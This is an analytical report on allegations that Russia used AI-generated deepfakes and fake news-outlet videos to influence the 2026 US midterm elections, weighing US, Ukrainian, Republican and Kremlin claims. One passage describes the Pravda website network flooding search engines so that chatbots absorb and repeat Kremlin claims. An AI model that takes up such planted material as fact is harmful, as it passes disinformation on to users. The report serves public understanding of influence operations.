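# Russian influence operations and AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

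## What was alleged, and the background needed to judge it

In the autumn of 2026, officials in Washington and Kyiv accused Russia of running a covert online campaign, partly with artificial intelligence (AI) tools, to discredit pro-Ukraine candidates in the US midterm elections of 3 November. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees, made the accusation on 21 October, citing a classified US intelligence report. Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation, a government body, said in November that the campaign had targeted candidates of both parties.

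NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that the Russian material included fabricated claims about Democratic candidates, AI-manipulated videos of celebrities, and fake posts under the names of real news outlets.

### Influence and interference

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, even if the statements it spreads are true. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses much the same definition. For example, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned a cluster of accounts originating in Russia that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. Someone who saw the institute's name in a post would have had no particular reason to think of Russia.

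Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, described to NPR how these operations usually work. Operators first plant a false claim or a divisive story on social media, or on a website posing as a news organisation or think tank. State media, automated accounts and, increasingly, paid influencers then repost it to spread it further, which researchers call amplification. The operators hope that real people will see it and pass it on. The origin of such material is hard to establish partly because, by that stage, the people repeating it are ordinary Americans who may well believe it.

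US officials use "election interference" to mean tampering with the voting process, whether in voter registration or in the casting or counting of votes. Himes distinguished this from influence on 21 October, when he told reporters that there was "a pretty robust influence environment" but nothing to suggest that any foreign state had either the capability or the intent to interfere. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) reports that both lawmakers stressed that no country was trying to hack election infrastructure or alter votes. *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (Meduza, 2026) reports that the intelligence agencies had also found no proven Russian attempt to break into the networks of political campaigns. All of this describes what the agencies knew two weeks before the vote, so it does not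 cover election day.

Influence is easy to confuse with interference, because influence operations are often about voting. Before the 2024 election, a Russian operation posted a fake video that purported to show someone tearing up ballots for Donald Trump. The operation destroyed no real ballots, so by the American definition this was influence. Terminology adds to the confusion, because European and Ukrainian officials speak of "foreign information manipulation and interference", which includes the conduct that Himes called influence. A Ukrainian statement about Russian "interference" in a US election may therefore refer only to videos and posts.

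The two Democrats also had a domestic reason to insist on the difference. Matishak reported that they assumed President Trump would reject an unfavourable result, and had rehearsed a scenario in which he seized on an isolated or even fabricated piece of intelligence to keep the new Congress from taking its seats in January. A loose claim that Russia had got into the voting system would have fitted that scenario. Himes wanted to be able to say on television that no intelligence briefing supported such a claim.

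### What the election decided, and why Moscow cared

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose the whole House of Representatives and a third of the Senate, as RBC-Ukraine's *US Congress elections and Ukraine* (2026) explains. Republicans held narrow majorities in both chambers going into the 2026 vote. In *U.S. Foreign Policy in Context of Midterm Elections*, an analysis for the Kyiv office of Germany's Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Chebotarov (2026) counted 53 Republican senators against 45 Democrats and two independents who sided with them. The House had 218 Republicans, 212 Democrats, one independent who sided with the Republicans, and four empty seats. To win control, the Democrats needed to gain six seats in the House and four in the Senate, where a Republican vice president would break a tie. Matishak wrote that the Republicans could lose both chambers.

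With margins this narrow, a few close races could decide control of a chamber, so an influence operation aimed at those races would not have to shift national opinion to be worthwhile.

Russia cares about the result because of the war in Ukraine. Congress funds American military aid to Ukraine and can write sanctions into law. By October 2026 it was also less accommodating to Russia than the White House was. *Russian disinformation campaign targets pro-Ukraine candidates ahead of midterms, lawmakers say* (Pieder, 2026) described a softening in the Trump administration's stance. The president had announced that Russia could sell diesel in the US market, and on 16 October he waived sanctions against countries that buy Russian energy. Congress had passed those sanctions with votes from both parties. David Tafuri, an international lawyer who used to work at the US State Department, argued in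 an interview with the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал (*Вибори для них критичні*, 2026) that the Kremlin understands that a change in the balance of the House and Senate could bring Ukraine more support. Linvill likewise told NPR that the main issue for Russia "is and has to be Ukraine".

This is a fairly strong motive, but it is not enough to tell exactly whom Russia would attack. If Moscow mainly feared a Democratic Congress, it would target Democrats in close races, whatever they had said about Ukraine. If it mainly feared the cross-party majority that passed the sanctions, it would have as much reason to target a Republican who voted for them as a Democrat.

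### What US authorities concluded about 2016 to 2024

Warner said on 21 October that Russia had spread disinformation against Democrats in every election cycle since 2016, and US authorities have published findings consistent with this for most of those cycles. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, intelligence agencies concluded in 2017 that Russia had tried to help Trump in 2016 by leaking hacked Democratic emails and pushing divisive messages on social media, and in 2021 that it had tried again in 2020 by denigrating Joe Biden. In 2018 a grand jury indicted twelve Russian intelligence officers over the 2016 hacking. For the 2022 midterms, Matishak cites a declassified intelligence assessment as a precedent for using Ukraine as a wedge issue. *Russia targets US 2022 midterm elections with information operations*, from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a non-governmental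 research institute, describes accounts that posed as enraged American voters, attacked Biden and other Democrats, and criticised aid to Ukraine. In March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russian companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, over an operation known as Doppelgänger, which it said they had carried out at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration, according to Michigan Public's *This is what Russian propaganda looks like in 2024* (2024). Later that year intelligence officials said that Russia was working to boost Trump and undermine Kamala Harris, while Iran worked against Trump, the Kyiv Independent reported. After the vote the Treasury said that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow nonprofit with close ties to Russian intelligence, had used AI tools to spread disinformation about the candidates, according to CNET's *Russia Used Gen AI to Spread Election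 Disinformation, US Says* (2025).

Many Republicans in Congress disputed the official view of Russia's purpose, arguing that Russia wanted to intensify American political fights and had no particular wish to see Trump win. Russia's purpose is much harder to prove than its involvement.

In October 2024, an official told reporters that Moscow aimed to erode support for congressional candidates who favoured helping Ukraine, Fortune (2024) reported. Officials would not say which candidates. The 2026 accusation is almost identical, and a record like this rightly makes it easier to believe. But the record cannot show who made a given video in 2026, and a long record can also tempt people to blame Russia for anything that looks familiar.

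The 2026 warning came from two opposition politicians, who described a document they could not show. In 2024, an official had briefed reporters under rules set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, had argued in July that the administration was cutting the staff and closing the centres that used to detect foreign influence campaigns. Much of the detail available to the public therefore came from universities, private companies, volunteers and journalists.

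### The sequence of events in 2026

The main dates are listed below. The first entry uses the term "deepfake", which means a video, image or audio recording made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not.

- Early September: Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian automated accounts, warned of videos in which deepfakes of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher urged people not to vote for Democrats, as Meduza later recounted.
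- 18 September: The New York Times reported that Russia had launched new online influence operations ahead of the midterms, some of them using AI-generated disinformation. Its sources, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), were US intelligence assessments, current and former officials, and researchers.
- Week of 12 October: The social network X announced that it had removed more than 13,000 accounts with links to disinformation campaigns. The figure, which appears in InternetUA's *Росія намагається вплинути на розстановку сил серед прихильників України* (2026), covers Russia, China and Iran together, so it does not measure the Russian share.
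- 20 October: An X account created the month before posted two fabricated videos with a false accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Early voting there had already begun. Within two days three teams of researchers had attributed the videos to a Russian operation.
- 21 October: Warner and Himes spoke to reporters about the classified report, which Congress had received earlier that week.
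- 3 November: Election day.
- November: The Centre for Countering Disinformation issued its statement.

Trackers and newspapers had been publicly describing the material for more than six weeks when the two lawmakers spoke. The Centre spoke even later, when anyone making a statement could draw on plenty of published work.

### The Centre for Countering Disinformation

The Centre (CCD) is a working body of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, chairs the council, so the Centre ultimately answers to him. Ukraine has been fighting off a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022 and depends on foreign support to do so. The Centre's superiors do not present it as a neutral observer. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, contributed a foreword to *Beyond the Battlefield* (2026), a joint study by the Centre and the European External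 Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. In it, he calls the information component an integral part of military operations and writes of the need for methods "to combat the enemy in the information sphere".

None of this means the Centre is wrong about Russia. It has more experience with Russian propaganda than almost anyone, and the joint study gives some idea of how it works. Between January 2025 and May 2026, the Centre monitored publications about Ukraine's bid to join the EU. Its detection tool found 244,000 publications with a combined 1.39 billion views. Among their sources, it flagged 2,660 that showed signs of inauthentic behaviour, such as coordinating their posts or artificially boosting each other's reach. The view count covers all the publications, not just those from the flagged sources.

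The study's claims are also more cautious than those in its forewords. In a note on method, the Centre describes its data as a selective sample and does not claim that they represent Russian activity as a whole. It sorts its sources into four layers: official state channels, outlets that the state controls, channels with links to the state, and sympathisers who repeat the same messages. It concedes that the border between the last two depends on analytical judgement and is not absolute. It also acknowledges that there is no formal attribution yet for Portal Kombat, a large pro-Russian network.

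American elections are further from the Centre's usual work. In the joint study, it examined what Russia tells Ukrainians, while the EU's diplomats covered audiences elsewhere in Europe. The Centre has commented on the United States before, judging by the title of *Russia intensifies information attacks on US using artificial intelligence*, from Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform. But its statements are not always based on its own investigations. Ukrinform's *Russia expands AI disinformation into cognitive warfare* describes the Centre using Telegram to pass on findings from Sensity AI, a deepfake detection company, about more than 1,000 synthetic videos, some aimed at Ukrainian soldiers and some at civilians.

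How much the Centre's November accusation is worth as evidence depends on its sources. If it rests on American research and press reports that were already in circulation, it repeats them and is not separate confirmation. It would deserve much more weight if the Centre had traced the accounts itself or had its own intelligence from inside Russia.

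## The case made by US lawmakers and Ukraine's Centre

### What Warner and Himes said on 21 October

Warner and Himes made their accusation at a round table with reporters on Capitol Hill. They had asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, for a briefing on election security, Landay (2026) reported for Reuters in *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation*. That week, Congress had also received the October intelligence report, a written assessment from the intelligence agencies. News accounts sometimes mention the briefing and sometimes the report, without making clear which of the lawmakers' points came from which.

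The central claim was that Russia was running an online misinformation campaign against Democrats, like those the agencies had tracked in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Warner said Russia, "similar to prior occasions, is going after Democrats", and Himes called its conduct "the same old, same old".

Himes also accused the Russians of trying to create "a sense of chaos and anarchy". "It's a carnival out there," he said, in a remark that NPR quoted. He gave distrust of institutions and of voting machines as examples of the message. Such a message can work without favouring a candidate, because someone who believes the machines are rigged may stay at home, or may vote and then reject the result, whoever wins.

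It could also help Trump contest a defeat, as the two Democrats feared he would. People who have read for weeks that voting machines cannot be trusted would more readily believe that foreigners had hacked them. Matishak reported that Warner and Himes had therefore sought assurances from Clayton and CIA director John Ratcliffe that both would be available on election day if the president made unfounded claims.

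The accounts differ more on Ukraine. Pieder reported in the Kyiv Independent that, according to the lawmakers, the briefing had revealed Russian efforts to undermine American backing for Ukraine, and the campaign particularly targeted candidates who had expressed support for the country. In Matishak's more cautious account, both lawmakers hedged about how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been and suggested only that Russia was using Ukraine as a wedge issue, one that splits people who might otherwise vote together. These claims are different because an operation can use Ukraine to start arguments among Americans without choosing its targets by how they voted on military aid. Their reports also differ on whether Republicans were among the targets.

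The lawmakers said that AI had accelerated the Russian effort and allowed operatives to target Americans more effectively, Pieder wrote, citing the American news outlet Politico. An operator who can generate a video, for example, does not have to spend time hiring actors and staging one. More effective targeting would mean something like writing many versions of one message, each in natural English and fitted to a particular group of voters, but the published accounts of the round table contain no example of this. According to Meduza, the October intelligence report describes Moscow using AI tools to spread disinformation and to undermine trust in individual candidates and in the elections as a whole. If Himes was right that the conduct was otherwise familiar, AI had changed how fast the messages came and how well they fitted their audience, but had left their content much the same.

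Himes also spoke about China, but two reporters who covered the same event reported claims of different strength. Matishak wrote that the assessment had found China was again conducting targeted influence efforts, as were Iran and North Korea. Landay reported that Himes said there was "no reason to believe" China was not making such efforts, which is a much weaker statement. Differences this large make it hard to reconstruct the classified assessment from press reports.

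### What stayed classified

Both men told reporters that classification limited what they could reveal. Himes said they could not give details of the misinformation Russia had spread. As a result, neither man said which fakes the agencies had examined, which candidates the report named, or how the agencies had traced the material to Russia.

The public also did not learn how sure the agencies were. American intelligence assessments usually state a level of confidence, which can differ between agencies. In January 2017, the CIA and the FBI judged with high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Trump's chances, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. Without a similar statement for 2026, an outsider cannot tell whether a given point in the October report was a firm finding or a probable one.

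At the round table, Warner mentioned two Democrats running for the Senate, James Talarico in Texas and Jon Ossoff in Georgia. In Landay's account, he was referring to news reports that fake advertisements made with AI were targeting these two in particular. Two days later, Pieder's article attributed the claim to Warner without mentioning the news reports. Because the article was about a classified briefing, readers would naturally assume the names came from intelligence. As Landay reports it, Warner also did not say who made the advertisements, and an American campaign could make one as easily as a Russian operative could.

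Meduza's headline has a similar problem. It attributes the conclusion that Russia was behind the celebrity deepfakes to US intelligence, but the article attributes it to Bot Blocker.

The claims about Talarico, Ossoff and the celebrities may still be true. Researchers have linked fake videos about Talarico to a Russian operation, but nobody has publicly shown that the October intelligence report confirms this.

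There are still fairly good reasons to trust the two lawmakers' general account. The agencies had shared the assessment with Congress, where Republicans sit on the same committees, and Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, had arranged another election security briefing for the following week. Republican colleagues could therefore have noticed if Warner and Himes had badly misdescribed the intelligence. The agencies also work for a Republican president who had just eased sanctions on Russia, so they had little political reason to invent a Russian campaign against Democrats. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*, reported that the two lawmakers described better access to intelligence under Clayton, which makes it less likely that they had seen only fragments of it.

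The two Democrats were not obviously preparing an excuse for defeat, since recent Reuters/Ipsos polls had put their party ahead nationally by high single digits or low double digits. But they had an interest in giving their version before Trump could offer a different one. The White House and Clayton's office did not immediately answer Reuters' requests for comment, so the public account of the report on 21 October came only from the two Democrats. The Russian embassy did not immediately respond either, and Moscow has denied meddling in earlier US elections.

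### The New York Times report of 18 September

The New York Times published a similar account a month before the round table. According to NV, a Ukrainian news outlet that summarised the article, classified US assessments from recent months had concluded that the Kremlin had authorised another digital influence campaign to spread content on social media and amplify divisions among Americans.

"Authorised" is a stronger word than anything the published accounts attribute to Warner or Himes. It means a decision by the Russian leadership, not just the involvement of Russian firms or sympathetic volunteers. Nobody could establish that from the videos alone. The agencies would need intercepted communications, a human source, or an inference from who pays and directs the operators. NV's summary does not indicate which of these they had.

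The newspaper also drew on researchers outside government. In the week before the article appeared, a network previously linked to Russian influence operations had posted two waves of apparently AI-generated videos on X and Bluesky. The videos made false or unsubstantiated claims about Democratic Senate candidates, including allegations of corruption and antisemitism. Some imitated reports by CNN, the BBC and The New York Times. Graphika, a company that analyses online threats, attributed the videos to Matryoshka, also called Operation Overload, a pro-Russian bot network that posts fakes under the logos of real news outlets. The videos targeted Ossoff in Georgia and the Democratic candidates in Ohio, North Carolina, Maine, New Hampshire, Alaska, Michigan, Texas and Iowa.

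American officials and researchers also told the newspaper that generative AI let foreign networks fabricate video and audio faster and more cheaply. This supports the lawmakers' later point about speed but does not show whether the messages had become more precisely targeted.

US officials told The New York Times that the Russian campaign appeared less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones, but a month later Himes described a carnival in which the Russians were "throwing everything out there". Both descriptions could be accurate, since an operation can try every theme it has without much coordination, and this one may have grown in the meantime. NPR reported on 23 October that Russia was stepping up its efforts. Himes's phrase describes the variety of the material, not its scale.

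The September article relied on reporters' own official sources, so it is very unlikely that Warner and Himes invented or seriously distorted what the agencies believed. The article is weaker evidence that the agencies were right. The assessments behind it and the report behind the October remarks came from the same agencies, and probably from much of the same intelligence, so an error in that intelligence could have affected both.

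### The Centre's November statement

The Centre accused Russia of running a covert campaign, with AI tools, to discredit pro-Ukraine candidates of both parties. Only the gist of this accusation is available, which makes it much harder to examine. Searches in English, Ukrainian and Russian found neither the text of the statement nor a news report quoting it, so its exact date, wording and any evidence it offered are unknown.

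Every part of that summary had been published by 23 October. Meduza, following Politico, had described an online campaign to discredit candidates, the use of AI tools, and the lawmakers' belief that Russia could target supporters of Ukraine in either party. Pieder went further and wrote, in an English-language newspaper based in Kyiv, that the lawmakers had reported the targeting of both parties.

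A competent independent investigation of a real campaign might reach the same conclusions, so the match does not prove that the Centre took its accusation from the press. New detail would be a better test, because an investigator who had traced the operation could normally supply something the Americans had not, such as a list of accounts, the name of a Russian contractor or an internal document. The gist contains no such detail. The most likely explanation is that the Centre repeated the American accusation, but without the text this is a guess.

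An earlier statement by the Centre, which Ukrinform reported in an undated article, is an example of such repetition. The Centre said on the messaging service Telegram that Russia had intensified its information attacks on the United States, using AI and a large network of disinformation sites. It credited the analysis to NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sources. The Centre said a network called Pravda had more than 150 websites in 49 countries and had published more than 3.6 million pieces of content in a single year.

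On AI, the Centre said that the sites "pollute" search engines and AI models. The network publishes so much material that search engines index it and AI systems absorb it, so a user who asks a chatbot about the news may get a Kremlin claim in reply. Warner and Himes described Russian operatives using AI tools to produce and aim messages, whereas the Pravda sites supply false material to AI systems that other people built. The earlier warning therefore cannot support the November accusation, even though both are about Russia, AI and the United States.

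Nothing in Ukrinform's account suggests that the Centre counted the websites or tested a chatbot itself. The Centre added the interpretation that Russia wanted to undermine citizens' trust in their own state. It named NewsGuard, which is good practice because sceptical readers can judge the company's work for themselves. But the post gave no evidence about Russia beyond what NewsGuard had already found.

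The Centre's Telegram posts can also be more categorical than its longer work. Its joint study with the EU treated the Pravda network, which researchers call Portal Kombat, as not yet formally attributed, but in the Telegram post the Centre stated flatly that Russia had built it. If the November accusation was a similar short post, it may have left out similar reservations.

The Centre does sometimes present findings of its own. In a case described in Ukrinform's *Russia expands disinformation campaign on migration in Ukraine*, it said it had analysed the information sources involved and had found that networks connected to the 85th Main Special Service Center of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, were spreading the same manipulative content at the same time.

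Other analysts can test a claim this specific by asking which channels the Centre means, whether the posts appeared together, and what connects the channels to the unit. If the November statement contained similar detail about the midterms, the guess that the Centre was repeating others would be wrong.

### Why two statements can be one source

On the likeliest reading, the accusation passed from the original posts to the Centre in roughly these steps:

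1. Operators put out false material about American candidates.
2. US intelligence agencies gather information about the operation and write a classified assessment.
3. Congress receives the assessment, and Clayton briefs Warner and Himes.
4. Warner and Himes tell reporters as much as classification allows.
5. Reuters, Politico and other outlets publish their accounts.
6. The Kyiv Independent and Meduza retell those accounts for other readers.
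7. The Centre issues its statement.

Only the agencies, at the second step, investigate what Russia did. Everyone after them passes on a conclusion and may drop a qualification, as happened with Warner's reference to news reports. More articles therefore don't add independent evidence. For example, Matishak and Landay give slightly different versions of Himes's words about voting machines because both reporters wrote down the same remark.

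How much the Centre's agreement adds to the agencies' report depends on whether it investigated separately. Suppose a reader initially thinks the campaign is as likely to exist as not, and the agencies are four times as likely to report such a campaign if it exists as if it does not. After their report, the reader should put the odds that it exists at 4 to 1, or 80%. If the Centre then investigates separately, is just as reliable and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the Centre simply repeats what it has read, the odds stay at 4 to 1, because it would have done so whether the agencies were right or wrong. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning does not depend on them.

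The Centre's endorsement probably adds only a little support to the accusation. The Centre might have kept quiet if its own monitoring had contradicted the claim, but an agency of a government at war with Russia has little incentive to reject a false accusation against Russia.

Similarly, the agreement between Warner and Himes is good evidence of what the agencies told them, but it adds no evidence that the agencies were right. Graphika's analysts could work from public social media posts when they attributed the September videos, so an error in the classified report would not necessarily carry over to their attribution.

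## The objections from Republicans and from Moscow

### Crawford's charge of selective disclosure

A spokesman for Rick Crawford of Arkansas, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, accused Warner and Himes of selectively disclosing details of a classified report. The spokesman called this a serious breach of trust at best and an obvious attempt to deceive the American people at worst. The spokesman also complained that the two Democrats were eager to talk about Russia but hardly mentioned China. This account comes from vlasti.net, a Ukrainian site that summarised Politico's article on the round table.

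A selective account can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose the report had ten pages on China and two on Russia, or described the Russian campaign as large but clumsy. Warner and Himes could then have described the Russian part accurately and still left the public with the wrong idea of the threat. Anyone who had read the report and disagreed with them would have had to disclose more of it to explain why. Crawford was in this position, which may be why his spokesman gave no example of what they had left out.

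The complaint about China has some merit. Landay reported that Himes himself spoke of "extremely targeted" Chinese efforts. A small operation aimed at a few carefully chosen races could do more damage than a large one that spreads its material widely, so the Russian campaign's size alone does not justify giving it most of the attention.

But the Democrats did discuss China. DiMolfetta reported that they described "more targeted Chinese influence efforts" at the round table. The two men said that the report also covered China and Iran, but that they had singled out Russia because of the scale of its efforts. "Scale" could refer to accounts, posts, money or views, and the published coverage gives no figure for any of these.

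As far as the published summaries show, Crawford's spokesman did not deny that Russia was running a campaign against Democrats or say that Warner and Himes were wrong. The spokesman accused them of disclosing details selectively, which more or less concedes that the details came from the report. Crawford also seems to have taken the subject seriously. According to InternetUA, Himes said that Crawford had arranged a briefing on election threats for the committee the week before the round table.

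It is harder to judge whether the two men broke the rules on classified material. They named no accounts, sources or methods, and what they said about Moscow's aims went little further than what an intelligence official had told reporters in October 2024. But that official spoke for the agencies, which can decide what to release, while Warner and Himes had no such authority. Crawford's spokesman reasonably complained that their description was incomplete, but his complaint casts little doubt on what they said about Russia.

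### What Moscow denied, and when

No Russian official seems to have answered the claims of 21 October directly, but officials made several related statements before and after the election.

In an address to the nation on 16 July, President Trump named Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as threats to the American electoral system. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, responded the next day with the flattest denial. *Russia Rejects Accusations of Interference in Electoral Processes in US* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him telling reporters that Russia "had no influence on the United States elections in any way". The Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported that Peskov also argued investigations had shown Russia was not involved.

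On 8 October a journalist asked Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry, about a warning from Italy's foreign minister that Russia might try to influence Italian elections. Zakharova replied that nobody had ever produced evidence of Russian participation, interference or influence in any form. She said later investigations had proved such stories to be inventions, and gave the United States as an example. The Russian news agency Interfax also quoted her as saying that meddling was "not our style", unlike that of Western political elites.

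Both officials ruled out influence as well as interference, so Moscow cannot defend their statements by saying it meant only that it had not tampered with voting machines.

Russia's best argument is about the burden of proof, since the October accusation rests on a document that the public cannot read, and readers are entitled to ask for more. Zakharova's much broader claim is false. The American indictment of twelve Russian intelligence officers in 2018 identified them by name and military unit and described how they had stolen and released Democratic emails. The officers have never stood trial, so no court has tested that evidence, but the prosecutors did present it. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated the 2016 election, reported in 2019 that Russia had interfered extensively, but he did not establish that Trump's campaign had conspired with Russia. Russian officials may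 be treating the second finding as if it cleared Russia of everything.

Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman behind a St Petersburg company whose staff had posed as Americans online, also contradicted the official Russian line. The day before the 2022 midterms, he said that "we" had interfered in US elections and would continue to do so. He held no government post and liked to provoke, so this was not an official confession.

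Moscow's denials, including Peskov's, have almost no value as evidence about 2026, because a government would deny a covert operation whether or not it had run one. The lack of an answer to the October claims is equally uninformative, because embassies often ignore reporters' questions. A denial would be stronger evidence if outsiders could check it, for example if Moscow let independent investigators examine the records of Social Design Agency, which the US Treasury linked to Doppelgänger.

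On 2 November, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the election an internal American matter and added that Trump would remain president and conduct his own foreign policy, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. This could suggest that Moscow had little to gain from influencing a congressional election, though Peskov did not make that argument. After the Republicans lost, he said he hoped Trump would continue his "peacemaking efforts", according to Meduza's *‘We sincerely hope Trump will continue his peacemaking efforts’* (2026).

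On 5 November Zakharova accused Congress of openly sabotaging attempts to normalise relations and spoke of a settled "anti-Russian consensus" there, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. The Russian government evidently regarded Congress as an obstacle, which supports the claim that it had a motive. But motive alone doesn't show that it faked videos about candidates, since many governments resent a foreign legislature without doing so.

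### The Democrats' own interest

Warner and Himes were Democrats, and their accusation could help their party in the election. They made it 13 days before the vote, after early voting had begun in Texas, and less than a week after Trump had waived sanctions on buyers of Russian energy. Saying that the Kremlin was attacking Democrats invited voters to see the Republicans as Moscow's choice. It could also lead them to dismiss any damaging story about a Democratic candidate as a Russian fake, even if it was true. Because the report was classified, the two men did not have to show their evidence.

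All this is a good reason to be careful with their emphasis and choice of examples, but a weaker reason to doubt the central claim, since Republicans on the same committees could compare that claim with the report.

They also insisted that no country was tampering with the vote, which makes it less likely that they were preparing to blame Russia for a defeat. A politician who wanted to call a lost election illegitimate would have had reason to leave open the possibility of tampering.

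The two men said they feared that Trump would be the one to use it. CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026) reports that they had prepared for the possibility that the president, in Himes's words, "is not going to accept the results". Trump had refused to accept losing the 2020 election. Matishak recounted that after Trump returned to office, he warned that election systems were vulnerable to foreign meddling, sent federal agents to scour state voter rolls, and gave cabinet-level posts to people who denied the 2020 result. The July address, with its four hostile countries, could have laid the groundwork for a later claim that one of them had hacked the vote.

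Himes was ready to rebut such a claim on television. He called that "the first step" but said it would not end the crisis.

The fear seems sincere, but it also served the party's interest. Democrats were ahead in the polls, and a party that expects to win benefits when people trust the count. Their insistence that no votes were at risk therefore needs support from someone else, and US officials have provided some. According to InternetUA, they told The New York Times that recent intelligence assessments had found no evidence of attempts to affect election systems in a way that could threaten the voting itself. These officials were probably relying on much of the same intelligence as the two Democrats, but they were not running a campaign.

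Speaking out was also risky, because people who hear for two weeks that Russia is active in an election may later find it easier to believe that Russia changed the result. Warner and Himes tried to prevent this by distinguishing influence from interference every time they described the threat, but some people who saw a headline about Russia and the midterms will not have read far enough to see that distinction.

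The Democrats did not need an excuse in the end. On 5 November, with counting still under way, Kommersant reported preliminary figures of 235 House seats and 52 Senate seats for the party. The two lawmakers had thought Trump would reject this kind of result. Their scenario of a blocked Congress was set in January 2027, so the November count could not rule it out.

### Why the public could not check

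In 2024, people could learn what the agencies thought of a particular fake without relying on politicians. The fabricated video of someone tearing up ballots for Trump began to spread on 24 October that year. The next day, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their voting systems, said in a joint public statement that Russian influence actors had made and spread it. The statement did not reveal the underlying intelligence, but it tied a named country to a video that anyone could look up.

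The Trump administration dismantled much of the machinery behind such warnings in 2025:

- **The FBI.** In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the Foreign Influence Task Force, which had investigated covert foreign operations and warned social media companies about suspicious accounts.
- **The Office of the Director of National Intelligence.** In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core work elsewhere in the office. The centre had coordinated the agencies' work on foreign influence, including their public updates before the 2024 election.
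- **CISA.** In February 2025 the agency put staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. It then ended federal funding for a centre through which state and local election officials shared warnings about threats.

The administration and its supporters argued that this kind of work had turned into policing what Americans say. The objection has some merit, because an official who declares a political video to be foreign and false is intervening in an argument among voters, and may be mistaken. Conservatives also accused social media companies for years of working with the government to suppress free speech, and many companies cut back their trust and safety work. Experts told The New York Times that the cutbacks had made influence operations harder to track, according to InternetUA.

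After the offices closed, the agencies still wrote assessments of what Russia was doing, but the public learned about them from members of Congress, who chose which parts to repeat. Crawford's spokesman objected to something very close to this. A public statement from the agencies would have protected much better against selective disclosure than a complaint afterwards.

Election officials had trouble getting information too. On Thursday 15 October, less than three weeks before the vote, intelligence officials tried to give some of them a closed briefing on threats to the midterms but could not establish a secure virtual connection, InternetUA reported, citing The New York Times. An American official confirmed that a technical problem had delayed the briefing and hoped to hold it the following week.

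The failed connection is not very troubling by itself, because secure connections sometimes fail and these briefings usually provide background, not intelligence that local officials must act on at once. It is more troubling that the briefing would have been the first of its kind in more than two years, although such briefings had been routine in earlier election cycles. The absence of a national election since November 2024 partly explains the gap. But the officials who ran the polling places and answered voters' questions about the machines were still waiting for a first briefing when early voting was about to begin in Texas, more than a month after Bot Blocker warned about the celebrity deepfakes.

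The classified report probably did not list everything Russia was doing. In October Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, described a new wave of posts that it attributed to Doppelgänger. US officials familiar with the intelligence reports told The New York Times that they were not aware of that campaign, although the agencies had noticed that Doppelgänger and Social Design Agency were becoming more active before the midterms. The 2025 cuts did not necessarily cause this gap, because companies had also found operations before the government did in earlier years.

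Clayton's office could have resolved much of the dispute between Crawford and the two Democrats by publishing a page or two that compared the Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts and gave the agencies' level of confidence in each finding. Readers could then have judged whether Warner and Himes had exaggerated Russia's share. Neither Landay nor Matishak mentions a public version of the report, though the office may have published something that they did not cite, or released something later.

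## Was Russia behind it?

The public could not read the October intelligence report, but several groups of researchers examined the posts, which were public. The researchers linked much of the material to Storm-1516, Matryoshka and Doppelgänger, three networks active in earlier elections. Researchers use "attribution" to mean a judgement about who carried out an operation, together with the evidence for it.

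There is good evidence that all three networks are Russian, but the evidence about who directs them is much stronger for some than for others. US authorities have named the companies behind Doppelgänger, for example, while nobody has publicly identified the people who run Matryoshka.

### "Pro-Russian", "Russian" and "ordered by the Kremlin"

News reports often use "pro-Russian," "Russian" and "ordered by the Kremlin" interchangeably, but they mean different things. A pro-Russian post serves Russia's interests, whoever wrote it. An American who opposes aid to Ukraine could write one without any contact with Russia. A Russian operation is the work of people in Russia or people they pay. An operation ordered by the Kremlin is one that officials close to the president told those people to carry out, or at least approved.

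A lot of activity is hard to attribute. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), a study for Google's threat intelligence group, describes a mixture of state media, intelligence services, contractors and sympathisers. The Russian government sponsors some of them and sets the talking points, but others spread its messages without explicit direction. Using contractors lets the government run more operations and deny them more easily. Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said in BBC News' *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns* (2026) that Western governments could quickly sanction state outlets such as RT, but that covert campaigns leave room for "plausible deniability".

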